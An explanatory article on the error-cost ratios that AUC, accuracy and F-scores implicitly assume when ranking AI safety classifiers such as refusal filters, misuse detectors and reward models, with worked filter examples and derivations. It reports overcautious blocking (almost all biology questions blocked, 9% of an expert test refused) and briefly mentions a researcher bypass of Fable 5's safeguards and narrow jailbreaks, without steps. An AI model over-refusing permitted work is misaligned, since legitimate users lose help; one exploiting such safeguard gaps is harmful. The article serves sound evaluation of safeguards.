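# The error costs that AUC, pairwise accuracy and F-scores assume when they rank safety classifiers

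## Safety classifiers, thresholds and the cost of an error

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a request, a response or a whole conversation is to be harmful, or how acceptable it is. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots to block dangerous requests, to find users who are planning violence, and to steer the training of new models. Every classifier misses some harm and raises some false alarms. An operator can adjust the score threshold to flag more content, which reduces misses but increases false alarms.

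Someone choosing between two classifiers usually sees a single score for each, computed on a labeled test set. Common scores are the area under the ROC curve (AUC), average precision, F1 and, for reward models, pairwise accuracy. When two classifiers make different mixtures of errors, ranking them by a single score requires weighing misses against false alarms. That weight is seldom reported with the score, and nobody asks the user to choose it. It can differ so much from what a deployment needs that the worse classifier ranks higher.

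### Refusal filters, misuse detectors and reward models

A refusal filter stops a chatbot from answering when it detects harmful content. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the filters around the company's model Claude Fable 5, which are smaller AI systems that check each interaction for dangerous hacking requests or outputs. The score inside such a filter is often a probability. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) build filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of their designs uses the chatbot's internal activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) to estimate the probability that the exchange is harmful.

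A flagged request is not always refused. In a two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a first classifier that uses little compute sends about a tenth of all traffic to a more accurate one that uses more, and only the second can trigger a refusal. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a less capable model answers most requests flagged on the Fable models, but attempts to extract a Fable model's hidden reasoning get no answer.

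Misuse detectors look for people and patterns of behaviour, and a human often makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles threats of violence in ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context, then dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. The company notifies the police when the danger to others looks imminent and credible. *Safety checks*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, describes a more automatic process. The mildest step is to delay a response while further checks run. The harshest step against an individual user is to block that user's identifier from all of the company's models, and OpenAI cannot currently reverse the block.

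A reward model scores the quality of a chatbot's responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for such models, describe the usual recipe: people or automated judges compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher number. Developers use the number as the target in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a chatbot learns to produce high-scoring answers. They also use it to filter training data, and for best-of-N, which means drawing N responses and keeping the one that scores highest. Of these uses only data filtering needs a cut-off. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that response 1 beats response 2 as

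exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Only the difference matters. Add 5 to every score for a given prompt and the probabilities stay the same, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own, and certainly not "acceptable with probability such-and-such".

"Positive" means the class that the classifier is meant to detect, which is harmful content for filters and misuse detectors, and an acceptable response for reward models. The dangerous error is therefore a missed positive when a filter lets a harmful request through, but a false alarm when a reward model gives a harmful response a high score.

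### Counting the errors

Filter A is a hypothetical refusal filter that scores each request either high or low, and the operator blocks every request that scores high. Of the million requests it handles, 1,000 are harmful. These are the positives, and their share of all requests, 1 in 1,000, is the base rate, π. Filter A gives a high score to 600 of the harmful requests and to 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones.

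Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of positives that the classifier flags (600 of 1,000, or 0.60). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags (9,990 of 999,000, or 0.01). Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive (600 of 10,590, or under 6%). Precision depends heavily on the base rate. On a test set that was half harmful, the same filter with the same recall and FPR would have a precision of 98%.

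A second invented filter, B, also has two score levels but flags requests much more readily. Its recall is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.10, so on the same traffic it catches 900 harmful requests and blocks 99,900 harmless ones.

The ROC curve plots a classifier's recall against its FPR at every threshold, from "flag nothing" (both zero) to "flag everything" (both one). A filter with two score levels has only one setting between those extremes, so its curve is two straight lines that meet at a corner. A's corner is at FPR 0.01 and recall 0.60, and B's is at FPR 0.10 and recall 0.90. The two curves cross at an FPR of about 0.07. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) expects curves to cross whenever the classifiers are close in performance, and cites a comparison in which only one of ten datasets had a classifier that dominated all the others.

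An operator can divert fewer requests by changing the classifier's threshold, which moves along the same curve and lowers recall, or by moving to a classifier with a better curve, which need not lower recall. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic credits the classifier's improved ability to tell benign questions from dual-use ones, and it checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful content. The 85% figure alone is not enough to determine how much of the drop came from a better curve and how much from a move along the old one.

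Both invented filters flag more often than some production filters do. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their filters refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats, and their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. Anthropic said only that Fable 5's safeguards at launch triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. A and B use round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

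### The cost of an error

To compare A with B someone has to say how bad a miss is. The cost ratio R is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. At R = 100, letting one harmful request through is as bad as blocking a hundred innocent ones. Much of the literature uses the same information in another form, the cost proportion c, which is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of both costs:

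c = 1 / (1 + R).

The value of c falls as a miss becomes more costly. It is 0.5 when the costs are equal, about 0.0099 when R = 100, and about 0.001 when R = 1,000.

With the two costs scaled to add up to one, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The average cost per item at a given threshold is then

expected loss = c(1 − π)FPR + (1 − c)π(1 − recall).

The first term is the fraction of traffic that is false alarms, multiplied by the cost of each one, and the second is the same product for misses. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses this expression as a common scale for comparing metrics, and Hand's loss differs from it only in notation. Multiplying the expression by 1 + R converts it back to units of the cost of one false alarm.

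The formula assigns no cost to correct decisions, even though a misuse detector's reviewers spend time on every flag, justified or not. Flores and colleagues account for this by measuring loss relative to a perfect classifier, whose true positives would also need review. If a review costs 1 and an undetected case costs 101, a miss costs 100 more than detecting the case and a false alarm costs 1 more than not flagging, so R is 100.

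### Where to put the threshold

A score is calibrated if it can pass for a probability: of the requests with a score of 0.2, one in five is harmful. For calibrated scores the best threshold follows in two lines. Flagging a request whose probability of harm is p costs c(1 − p) on average, because with probability 1 − p the flag is a false alarm. Letting the request through costs (1 − c)p. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

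c(1 − p) ≤ (1 − c)p,

and since −cp appears on both sides, what remains is p ≥ c. The operator should flag everything that scores at least c.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule for general costs and showed that it can be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Similarly, a refusal filter with R = 100 should block a request that is 99% likely to be innocent. Flores and colleagues derive the same threshold by treating the expected loss over all traffic as a function of the threshold and setting its derivative to zero. The loss is lowest where the share of positives among items right at the threshold equals c. The rule can omit the base rate only because a calibrated score already accounts for it. A score calibrated on a test set that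 is half harmful will be far too high on traffic where harm is rare.

Anthropic's filters roughly follow this rule. The company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag requests that are probably benign, and calls the extra band a "safety margin". It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, saying that misuse there could be catastrophic, and chose a wider margin for the later Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking. When a miss would do more harm, c is smaller and the classifier flags more requests. An irreversible block, such as OpenAI's, calls for a higher threshold because a false alarm does lasting damage to an innocent user, and OpenAI reserves the step for violations in which it has high confidence. An operator may therefore need a different threshold for each action it bases on the same score.

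In practice, thresholds depend on more than error costs. Anthropic also wants the margin because many jailbreaks (tricks that get a request past the filter) are narrow, and with a wide margin a small breach exposes only harmless material. The rule p ≥ c doesn't account for an adversary who is working to lower p. Cunningham and colleagues derived their threshold from an alarm budget, a cap on the share of traffic that the filter may refuse, rather than from costs.

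Many scores are not calibrated. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practitioner's guide to fast classifiers, Roitman (2026) calls the confidence that chatbots express in words notoriously poorly calibrated. Uncalibrated scores may still rank cases correctly. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, produces probabilities that are too extreme but rankings that tend to be right. Elkan recommends trying different thresholds on data to find the one to use, which Flores and colleagues point out amounts to recalibrating the score.

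### Metrics that need no threshold

The right threshold depends on c, and benchmark publishers do not know c for every future user. Metrics that need no threshold, such as AUC, are appealing because the user sets no parameters, so any two researchers get the same value from the same data. Hand counts the lack of a threshold among AUC's merits, but then shows that the metric still has error costs built into it.

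The term "threshold-free" covers several procedures, though. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is recall averaged over all false positive rates, each counted equally. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive outscores a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Average precision is precision averaged over levels of recall. Both metrics use every threshold, including many at which no operator would run the classifier.

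Neither pairwise accuracy nor best-of-N accuracy uses a threshold. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, computes pairwise accuracy as the share of response pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Best-of-N accuracy is stricter, giving credit only if the preferred response outscores three others. Most of RewardBench 2 also uses this four-candidate format, in which random guessing scores 25%.

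F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, depends on a threshold, unlike AUC and pairwise accuracy. An evaluator either fixes the threshold, often at 0.5, or tries all of them and reports the highest F1. In the second case the user has no threshold to set, but the score still describes the classifier at a single threshold, which the evaluator chose to maximise F1 rather than to minimise any user's loss.

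Plain accuracy counts every error the same, so R = 1, and Flores and colleagues show that it equals one minus twice the expected loss at c = 0.5. On the million requests above, filter A is 99.0% accurate and filter B 90.0%, but having no filter at all is 99.9% accurate, so accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a safety filter. Still, when Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, ICML and FAccT, followed by AUC. More than half of the papers on binary classifiers at those two conferences used accuracy.

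### Two filters at two prices

AUC avoids that problem. When the ROC curve is made of two straight lines, the area under it is (1 + recall − FPR)/2, which is 0.795 for filter A and 0.90 for filter B. By the usual reading of AUC, B is clearly the better classifier.

The losses per million requests, with a false alarm costing 1, are as follows.

| | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Loss at R = 100 | Loss at R = 1,000 |
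|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Filter A | 9,990 | 400 | 49,990 | 409,990 |
| Filter B | 99,900 | 100 | 109,900 | 199,900 |

At R = 100, filter A halves the loss. Filter B catches 50% more harmful requests than A, but its 99,900 false alarms add more loss than it prevents, so the operator would do better to switch it off. The threshold rule leads to the same conclusion. Only 0.89% of the requests that B scores high are harmful, so their calibrated score would be 0.0089. This is just below c = 0.0099, so the operator should let them through. A's high score corresponds to a calibrated score of 0.057, well above c.

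At R = 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.001 and both high scores exceed it. B catches 300 more harmful requests than A, which are worth 300,000 false alarms, and raises about 90,000 more false alarms. B's loss is therefore less than half of A's. The ranking of the two filters reverses at a ratio close to 300.

AUC is 0.795 for A and 0.90 for B in both columns, so it ranks B first both where B is much the better filter and where B is worse than no filter. AUC is calculated without R, but the ranking it gives is right only for some values of R, so choosing a filter by AUC implicitly assumes a value of R.

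## Setting the cost of a missed harm against a false alarm

An operator who doesn't want to default to the cost ratio R that AUC implies has to choose R before looking at any scores, because anyone who already knows which filter scored higher can find a ratio that favours it. The choice depends on the deployment: what happens after a flag, whether one flag takes attention away from another, how much of the traffic is harmful, and how much damage a miss does.

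### What a flag sets off

The harm from a false alarm is whatever the operator's action does to an innocent user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes actions ranging from a pause while a separate check runs to an account ban. In between are extra monitoring, stricter blocking and an invitation to apply for vetted access.

Suppose that one miss does as much damage as 100 wrongful refusals. The table below holds that damage fixed and varies only the action. The costs are invented, and we assume that each action stops the harm completely. The last column applies these costs to filters A and B on the same million requests, 1,000 of them harmful.

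| Action on a flag | Cost of a false alarm, in wrongful refusals | R | Best threshold (c) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second classifier checks the request | 0.02 | 5,000 | 0.02% | Filter B |
| A weaker model answers | 0.2 | 500 | 0.2% | Filter B |
| Refusal | 1 | 100 | 1% | Filter A |
| Account ban | 50 | 2 | 33% | Neither |

Fewer than 6% of the requests that A flags are harmful, so banning people because either filter flagged them would do more damage than it prevents. People who fully agree on how bad a harm is can still need four different values of R.

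The assumption that the action stops the harm is weakest for rerouting. When Fable 5's classifiers fire, a weaker model answers and the user gets a notice, which Anthropic calls a far better experience than a refusal. But the weaker model may also give a malicious user some help. A miss therefore adds only the extra help that the stronger model would give, which is sometimes none. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to produce one exploit. Anthropic then found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit.

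How much a false alarm matters also depends on whether the user can see the action. A user who knows about a false alarm can rephrase the request or go elsewhere, but one who doesn't may rely on a worse answer. Anthropic at first hid a Fable 5 safeguard that restricted work on frontier AI development, then told Fortune (2026) that hiding it had been the "wrong tradeoff" and that it would make the safeguard visible.

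### Flags that compete for reviewers

A refusal filter can judge each request separately because refusing one doesn't reduce its capacity to refuse others. But if human reviewers can read only K conversations, each false alarm they read takes a place that a real case might have had. Flores and colleagues compare this to allocating intensive care beds.

With a fixed K, the choice between classifiers no longer depends on R. Let P be the number of harmful items and T the number that reach a reviewer. There are K − T false alarms and P − T misses, so the loss, in units of one false alarm, is

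(K − T) + R(P − T) = K + RP − (1 + R)T.

When two classifiers differ only in T, the one with the larger T has the lower loss at every R. The operator still needs R to decide how many reviewers to hire.

Filters A and B show how much capacity can matter. If reviewers can read 5,000 of the million requests and draw them at random from those that score high, they find about 283 harmful ones with A and 45 with B. B overtakes A only at about 70,000 reviews, long after reviewers using A have read all its high-scoring requests and moved on to the rest, which are almost all harmless. Flores and colleagues add the condition that more than K items must be worth flagging. If reviewers have time to spare, filling the quota wastes it, and the operator again decides each case by the threshold c.

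An alarm budget can look like a quota without fixing the number of refusals. Three systems that Cunningham and colleagues tuned to the 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries on production traffic. Such a system doesn't make one request wait for another, and a wave of attacks would produce more refusals.

### How much harm the traffic contains

Filter B raises the false positive rate by 0.09 over filter A and raises recall by 0.30. B is therefore the better filter when R × π × 0.30 is greater than (1 − π) × 0.09, that is, when

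R > 0.3 × (1 − π) / π.

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives the crossing point near 300 found earlier. If the base rate is wrong, the crossing point can shift a lot.

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, built a safety classifier for Taiwanese users, and their dataset has a much larger share of harmful content than the traffic behind it. They started with 21,012 distinct prompts that people had sent to an experimental assistant. Automated tools selected 930 of these for annotation, and annotators marked 48 as harmful, or one in 438 of the original prompts. The finished dataset is 7.18% harmful because it also includes harmful posts from a bulletin board and harmful prompts written by a language model. Chu and colleagues defend that share as close to the one in ToxicChat, another collection of real conversations, so the harmful share also varies between sources of real traffic.

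When one prompt in 438 is harmful, B beats A once R exceeds 131. When 7.18% of prompts are harmful, B beats A once R exceeds about 4. So an operator of that assistant who took π from the finished dataset would pick B for almost any harm worth filtering.

The figure of one in 438 is probably too low, since the automated tools will have missed some harmful prompts. It also depends on the annotators' policy of counting a prompt as harmful only if a filter should block it outright, and leaving sensitive or controversial prompts for the chatbot to handle. An operator with a stricter policy would find a higher base rate in the same prompts. The base rate also has to use the same unit as the system's decisions, so a rate per request is of no use for a system that bans accounts.

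### Bounding R from below and above

Most people can say whether preventing one harm is worth 20 false alarms, and whether it is worth a million, even though few can say offhand what R should be. Flores and colleagues borrow a procedure from medicine, where clinicians rule out thresholds so low that the harms of treatment outweigh any realistic benefit, and thresholds so high that no patient would demand that much certainty before acting. Since R = (1 − c)/c, the lowest defensible threshold c gives the highest defensible R.

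Their example is tamoxifen, a drug for preventing breast cancer. Published guidance disagrees on whether treatment should start at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. These cut-offs correspond to R values of about 59, 49 and 32, which differ by less than a factor of two.

A team choosing between filters A and B to block help with phishing could work in the same way. To find a lower bound, it starts with a number of wrongful refusals that everyone would accept to stop one phishing campaign and raises it until someone objects, perhaps at 50. To find an upper bound, it starts with a number that everyone rejects and lowers it until someone would accept it, perhaps at 1,000. The team should also record the basis for each bound. A lower bound based on the money lost and hours spent cleaning up in past incidents is fairly reliable. An upper bound is often less reliable, and for harms that have never happened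 it may be little more than a guess.

A team can check its lower bound against its past decisions. Filter A raises about 17 false alarms for each harmful request it catches, so a team that runs A and is content with it has already accepted an R of at least 17. Switching from A to B adds about 300 false alarms for each additional harmful request caught. A team with a firm lower bound of 400 can therefore choose B without agreeing on an upper bound. If the team's range is 50 to 1,000, either filter could be the better choice, so the team has to narrow the range or use a scoring rule that averages over it.

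### Harms of unequal severity

A filter might cover both spam and weapons advice, on traffic with 990 spam requests and 10 requests for weapons advice. If a missed spam request is as bad as 5 false alarms and a missed weapons request is as bad as 10,000, the average R is about 105. Suppose one filter misses 400 spam requests and no weapons requests, while another misses 390 spam requests and all 10 weapons requests. Both have a recall of 0.60 and, at R = 105, a loss from misses of 42,000. Weighting the two kinds of miss separately gives a loss of 2,000 for the first filter and 101,950 for the second.

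The average R is safe to use only if a filter's recall is the same for every kind of harm, which may not be true. It is better to give each kind its own R, count its misses separately and add up the losses. This requires results by severity, which some developers publish. OpenAI reports that Astra, without its outside filters, responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses.

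Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale can rank harms by severity, which helps a team notice when it has grouped very different harms together. It doesn't set how many false alarms a missed harm is equivalent to, so someone still has to choose each R.

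The cost of a false alarm also varies between users. In its notice on trusted access, OpenAI warned security professionals that its classifiers might affect their work while it calibrated them, and offered vetted access to those who need more permissive models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for users flagged as potentially high risk. R may still be the same for these users. An ambiguous request is more likely to be harmful when it comes from one of them, so it can cross an unchanged threshold.

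### A second safeguard behind the filter

False alarms matter less when a safeguard checks flagged requests, as in the first row of the table. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system refused 0.05%, so about one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a refusal. They had set the first stage of an earlier version to catch the vast majority of known attacks, which makes sense when a false alarm mainly uses some extra computing time. Anthropic puts the extra computing cost of the whole final system at about 1%.

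A later safeguard that checks the requests the filter let through reduces the expected harm from each miss. If it stops a share s of the filter's misses, the filter's R falls to R(1 − s). With R = 400 the operator should choose filter B, but if a later safeguard stops half of what either filter misses, R falls to 200 and filter A is better.

The share s is easy to overestimate because it is the later safeguard's recall on requests that the filter missed, which may be hard for other classifiers too. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked a set of jailbreak attempts, two classifiers built from language models gave more similar rankings than one of them and a probe of the chatbot's activations did. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make its safeguards less likely to fail together.

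Some later safeguards act only after the chatbot has answered. A ban, for example, can still prevent further answers. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single missed response. On that view, the cost of one miss is well below the cost of the attack.

### What three deployments reveal

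Cunningham and colleagues chose outright refusal. They write that an earlier system's viability was limited by its 0.38% refusal rate and 23% computing overhead, and they present a rate of 0.05% as fit for production. They therefore judged 3,800 refusals per million queries too many and 500 acceptable. This limits the total cost of false alarms but doesn't give R, because they don't report how many of the refused queries were harmful. The system raised 49 false alarms for each harmful query it caught if 10 of the 500 were real attempts to get weapons advice, and 499 if only one was.

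At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic chose rerouting and accepted flags in up to 5% of sessions. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because sessions and queries are different units and Fable 5's filters cover more topics, but one would expect a much higher rate with a milder action. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company expected to reroute fewer harmless requests as testing continued after the launch. For biology, Anthropic says the alternative to a very broad filter was to hold the model back for weeks or months. A filter with a great many false alarms can be better for most users than that delay.

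The session average doesn't show how unevenly flags affect users. Biologists found almost all of their questions blocked, while many other users never saw a flag. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Anthropic's launch figures also don't show what share of flags were false.

A missed harm can also bring a government response, as in the Amazon episode. The US government imposed export controls after learning of the bypass, and Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and the related, less restricted Mythos 5 for all users. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic said the bypass exposed no dangerous capability unique to the model. If so, the miss did little direct harm, and much of its cost to the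 company came from the government's response. A business that copied Anthropic's threshold would be including that cost in its own trade-off between misses and false alarms.

For GPT-6 Astra, published results allow a rough calculation. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested the model with its safeguards on biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, against 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, against 99%. Recall rose by 16.7 points and the false positive rate by 3.7 points, so the change pays off when

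R > (0.037 / 0.167) × (1 − π) / π.

R must exceed about 22 if one relevant request in 100 is harmful, and about 220 if one in 1,000 is. OpenAI's own tests of the two models on severe and benign biology prompts, without outside filters, give nearly the same thresholds, about 20 and 200. OpenAI publishes neither the base rate nor a value for R. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so a miss may do more harm. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that answers counted as non-refusals vary widely in risk.

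### The objection that nobody can measure these costs

Many people will find this exercise artificial. No one knows how much harm a failed attempt at a biological weapon would have done if it had succeeded, and it isn't obvious that this harm belongs on the same scale as an afternoon a biologist loses to a false alarm. The two errors also affect different people, since false alarms fall on users, while most victims of a miss have never used the chatbot. A number chosen in a meeting may look like a measurement even when people still disagree about the moral question behind it.

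Flores and colleagues reply that a team still makes a choice about R when it leaves the number out. They show that the common metrics are weighted averages of the expected loss across cost ratios, and that each metric weights the ratios differently. Accuracy puts all the weight on R = 1, so a team that declines to set R because the costs are too uncertain, and then ranks its filters by accuracy, has treated a missed weapons request as no worse than one wrongful refusal.

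The reply is right about the metrics, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate of R correct. It supports a range for R with stated reasons, which other people can dispute. A range can be enough to act on. In the tamoxifen example, Flores and colleagues compared four risk models over the contested cut-offs, and the model that looked worst across all possible thresholds was the best within that range. If one classifier has higher recall and fewer false alarms at every useful setting, a team can choose it without estimating R. If the curves cross within the range the team can defend, the choice of classifier depends on the disputed costs, and a more precise AUC won't settle it.

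## The error costs that AUC assumes

When one request in 1,000 is harmful, filter A is best if R is between about 17 and 300, and filter B is best if R is between about 300 and 9,000. Below 17 no filter is worth running, and above 9,000 the operator should refuse every request. AUC ranks B first whatever the value of R. Researchers have reached two different answers about which error costs would justify ranking classifiers by AUC, because those costs depend on how the operator sets the threshold.

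### Ordered pairs and average recall

Filter A scores the harmful request higher in 59.4% of pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and gives both the same score in 40.2%. AUC counts each tie as half, so A's AUC is 0.594 + 0.201 = 0.795. Filter B scores the harmful request higher in 81% of pairs and ties on 18%, which gives 0.90. B has the higher AUC because it has far fewer ties, even though it scores the harmless request higher in 1% of pairs, compared with 0.4% for A.

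In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) object that the chance of ordering a positive and a negative case correctly, which AUC measures, is hardly relevant to most classification problems. A safety filter has to decide on each request by itself, not pick the harmful one from a pair. Scoring a harmful request above a harmless one helps only if the threshold falls between the two scores.

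AUC also averages recall evenly over all false positive rates, so rates up to 1% get only 1% of the weight. Few operators would run a refusal filter at the higher rates, which get the other 99%. Cunningham and colleagues chose a refusal rate of 0.1%. If nearly all ordinary conversations are harmless, that is close to the false positive rate, and about 99.9% of AUC's weight lies above it.

A filter that catches no harm at FPRs below 1% and all of it at 1% and above has an AUC of 0.99. AUC ranks it above a filter that has an AUC of 0.98 but catches 80% of the harm at an FPR of 0.1%. An operator who can accept an FPR of at most 0.1% would catch nothing with the higher-ranked filter.

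The same thing happens on a smaller scale with A and B. A's curve is higher at every FPR below 7%, which gives A a lead of 0.018 in area. B gains 0.123 over the other 93% of the range, so B has the higher AUC.

Hand thinks an even spread over false positive rates is unlikely to suit any real problem, but his main objection concerns what the even spread implies about costs.

### Hand's derivation

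Hand calls the class to be detected class 0 and gives it the low scores, so Hand's cost proportion refers to a miss. In the argument below, positives score high and c still refers to a false alarm. The argument is the short version by Hand and Anagnostopoulos, who assume calibrated scores.

An operator who knows c sets the threshold at c. If FPR(c) and recall(c) are the classifier's rates at that threshold, the lowest loss the operator can reach is

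L(c) = c(1 − π)FPR(c) + (1 − c)π(1 − recall(c)).

The person choosing the classifier may not know c yet, and can then average L(c) over the values that seem plausible. Suppose that this evaluator picks the values in a peculiar way, by drawing a random item from the test set and using the score that the classifier gave it as c. Let f be the distribution of the scores of all items, f₁ that of the positives and f₀ that of the negatives. Calibration means that a share s of the items scored s are positive, so

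s f(s) = π f₁(s) and (1 − s) f(s) = (1 − π) f₀(s).

With these two equations, the part of the average loss that comes from false alarms becomes

∫ c(1 − π)FPR(c) f(c) dc = π(1 − π) ∫ FPR(c) f₁(c) dc.

In the integral on the right, c is the score of a random positive, and FPR(c) is the share of negatives that score above it. The integral is therefore the chance that a random negative outscores a random positive, which is 1 − AUC. The part that comes from misses turns into π(1 − π) ∫ (1 − recall(c)) f₀(c) dc. That integral is the chance that a random positive scores below a random negative, which is 1 − AUC again. Adding the two parts gives

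average loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

The factor 2π(1 − π) depends only on the test set, so ranking classifiers by AUC is the same as ranking them by this average loss. The equivalence requires picking c in this peculiar way.

Hand's original proof assumes that the operator finds the best threshold for each c, which has the same effect as calibrating the scores, so it doesn't need calibrated scores. No operator would choose a threshold where the ROC curve sags, so Hand bridges any sag with a straight line before doing the calculation. This step doesn't change the curves of A and B, which have no sags.

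The problem is that f depends on the classifier. AUC therefore averages the losses of two filters with different score distributions over different costs, although a missed phishing request does the same harm whichever filter misses it. Hand calls AUC incoherent for this reason, and likens it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and then comparing the numbers. In one of Hand's examples, two ROC curves both have an AUC of 0.75, but the weight AUC puts on the two errors being equally bad is about 0.7 for one curve and zero for the other. Hand and Anagnostopoulos credit Jørgen Hilden with noticing the problem in 1991.

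### The implied costs for filters A and B

Each of the two filters has only two calibrated scores, so AUC averages each filter's loss over only two cost ratios. On a ROC curve made of straight lines, every line corresponds to one ratio, at which both of its ends give the same loss. Hand's formula for it, rewritten in terms of R, is

R = (1 − π)/π × (increase in FPR) / (increase in recall),

where the increases are those from one end of the line to the other. The weight on that ratio is the share of all items with the corresponding score. The first line of A's curve runs from the origin to an FPR of 0.01 and a recall of 0.60. On a test set that is half harmful its ratio is 0.01/0.60, or 1/60, and its weight is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.305.

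| Harmful share | Filter | R, with its weight | Average loss | Divided by 2π(1 − π) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | A | 1/60 (0.305) and 2.5 (0.695) | 0.1025 | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Half | B | 1/9 (0.5) and 9 (0.5) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | A | 17 (0.011) and 2,470 (0.989) | 0.00041 | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| 1 in 1,000 | B | 111 (0.101) and 8,990 (0.899) | 0.00020 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the lowest loss A's operator can achieve is 0.0082 at R = 1/60 and 0.1439 at R = 2.5. The weighted average is 0.305 × 0.0082 + 0.695 × 0.1439 = 0.1025. Dividing by 2π(1 − π), which is 0.5 on a balanced test set, gives 0.205, and subtracting 0.205 from one gives the AUC of 0.795. The same calculation checks the other rows.

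AUC doesn't change with the base rate, but the error costs it assumes do. On the balanced test set, 30% of the weight for filter A falls on a ratio at which one wrongful refusal is as bad as 60 missed harms, which hardly anyone who runs a safety filter believes. On traffic with one harmful request in 1,000, every ratio is 999 times as high, and nearly all of the weight falls on ratios in the thousands. None of A's weight and only a tenth of B's falls between 50 and 1,000, the range the phishing team chose for R.

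AUC measures filter A's loss only at an R of 17, where the filter is no better than having no filter, and at an R of 2,470, where it is no better than refusing every request. Filter A is worth running between those values, but AUC doesn't measure the loss there. For any filter with two score levels, AUC measures the loss only at the two ends of the range where the filter is useful. For a filter with more levels, it also measures the loss at some ratios in between.

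One can check whether the difference in costs affects the ranking by applying the same ratios and weights to both filters and converting the results to the AUC scale.

| Ratios and weights used for both filters | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Those of filter A | 0.795 | 0.9255 |
| Those of filter B | 0.9255 | 0.90 |

B does much better than A under the costs AUC assumes for A, but worse under the costs it assumes for B. When R is 8,990, neither filter can improve on refusing everything, so they tie. When R is 111, A's loss is about half of B's. AUC compares A's result in the first row with B's in the second, so it never compares the two filters at the same costs.

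Hand also found a reversal in real data, using two simple models that classified a small set of bank customers as good or bad. The second model had the higher AUC, 0.591 to 0.567, but the first had the higher H-measure, 0.038 to 0.035. The H-measure is Hand's alternative to AUC and uses one cost distribution for all classifiers. Both models were barely better than chance and the margins were small, so the example provides little evidence of how often such reversals happen.

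### Random thresholds

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but reject the assumption that operators choose the best threshold. Many users of a classifier have never seen its ROC curve, and the best threshold on validation data may be poor on new data. They consider a metric that assumes optimal thresholds too optimistic.

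They separate the threshold from the costs. The cost proportion c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Independently of that, the operator draws a random item and uses its score as the threshold. With the two costs adding up to one, as before, the average loss is

π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²)/4.

Flach and colleagues give a figure twice as large because they let the two costs add up to two. The second term and the factor in front of 1 − AUC are the same for every classifier on a given test set. A given increase in AUC therefore lowers the average loss by the same amount for every classifier, and Hand's objection no longer applies.

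*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) explains the formula in words. The random item is positive with probability π. On average, half of the positives and a fraction 1 − AUC of the negatives then score above it, so recall is 1/2 and the false positive rate is 1 − AUC. With probability 1 − π the item is negative, and on average recall is then AUC and the false positive rate is 1/2. Putting these rates into the expected loss gives the formula.

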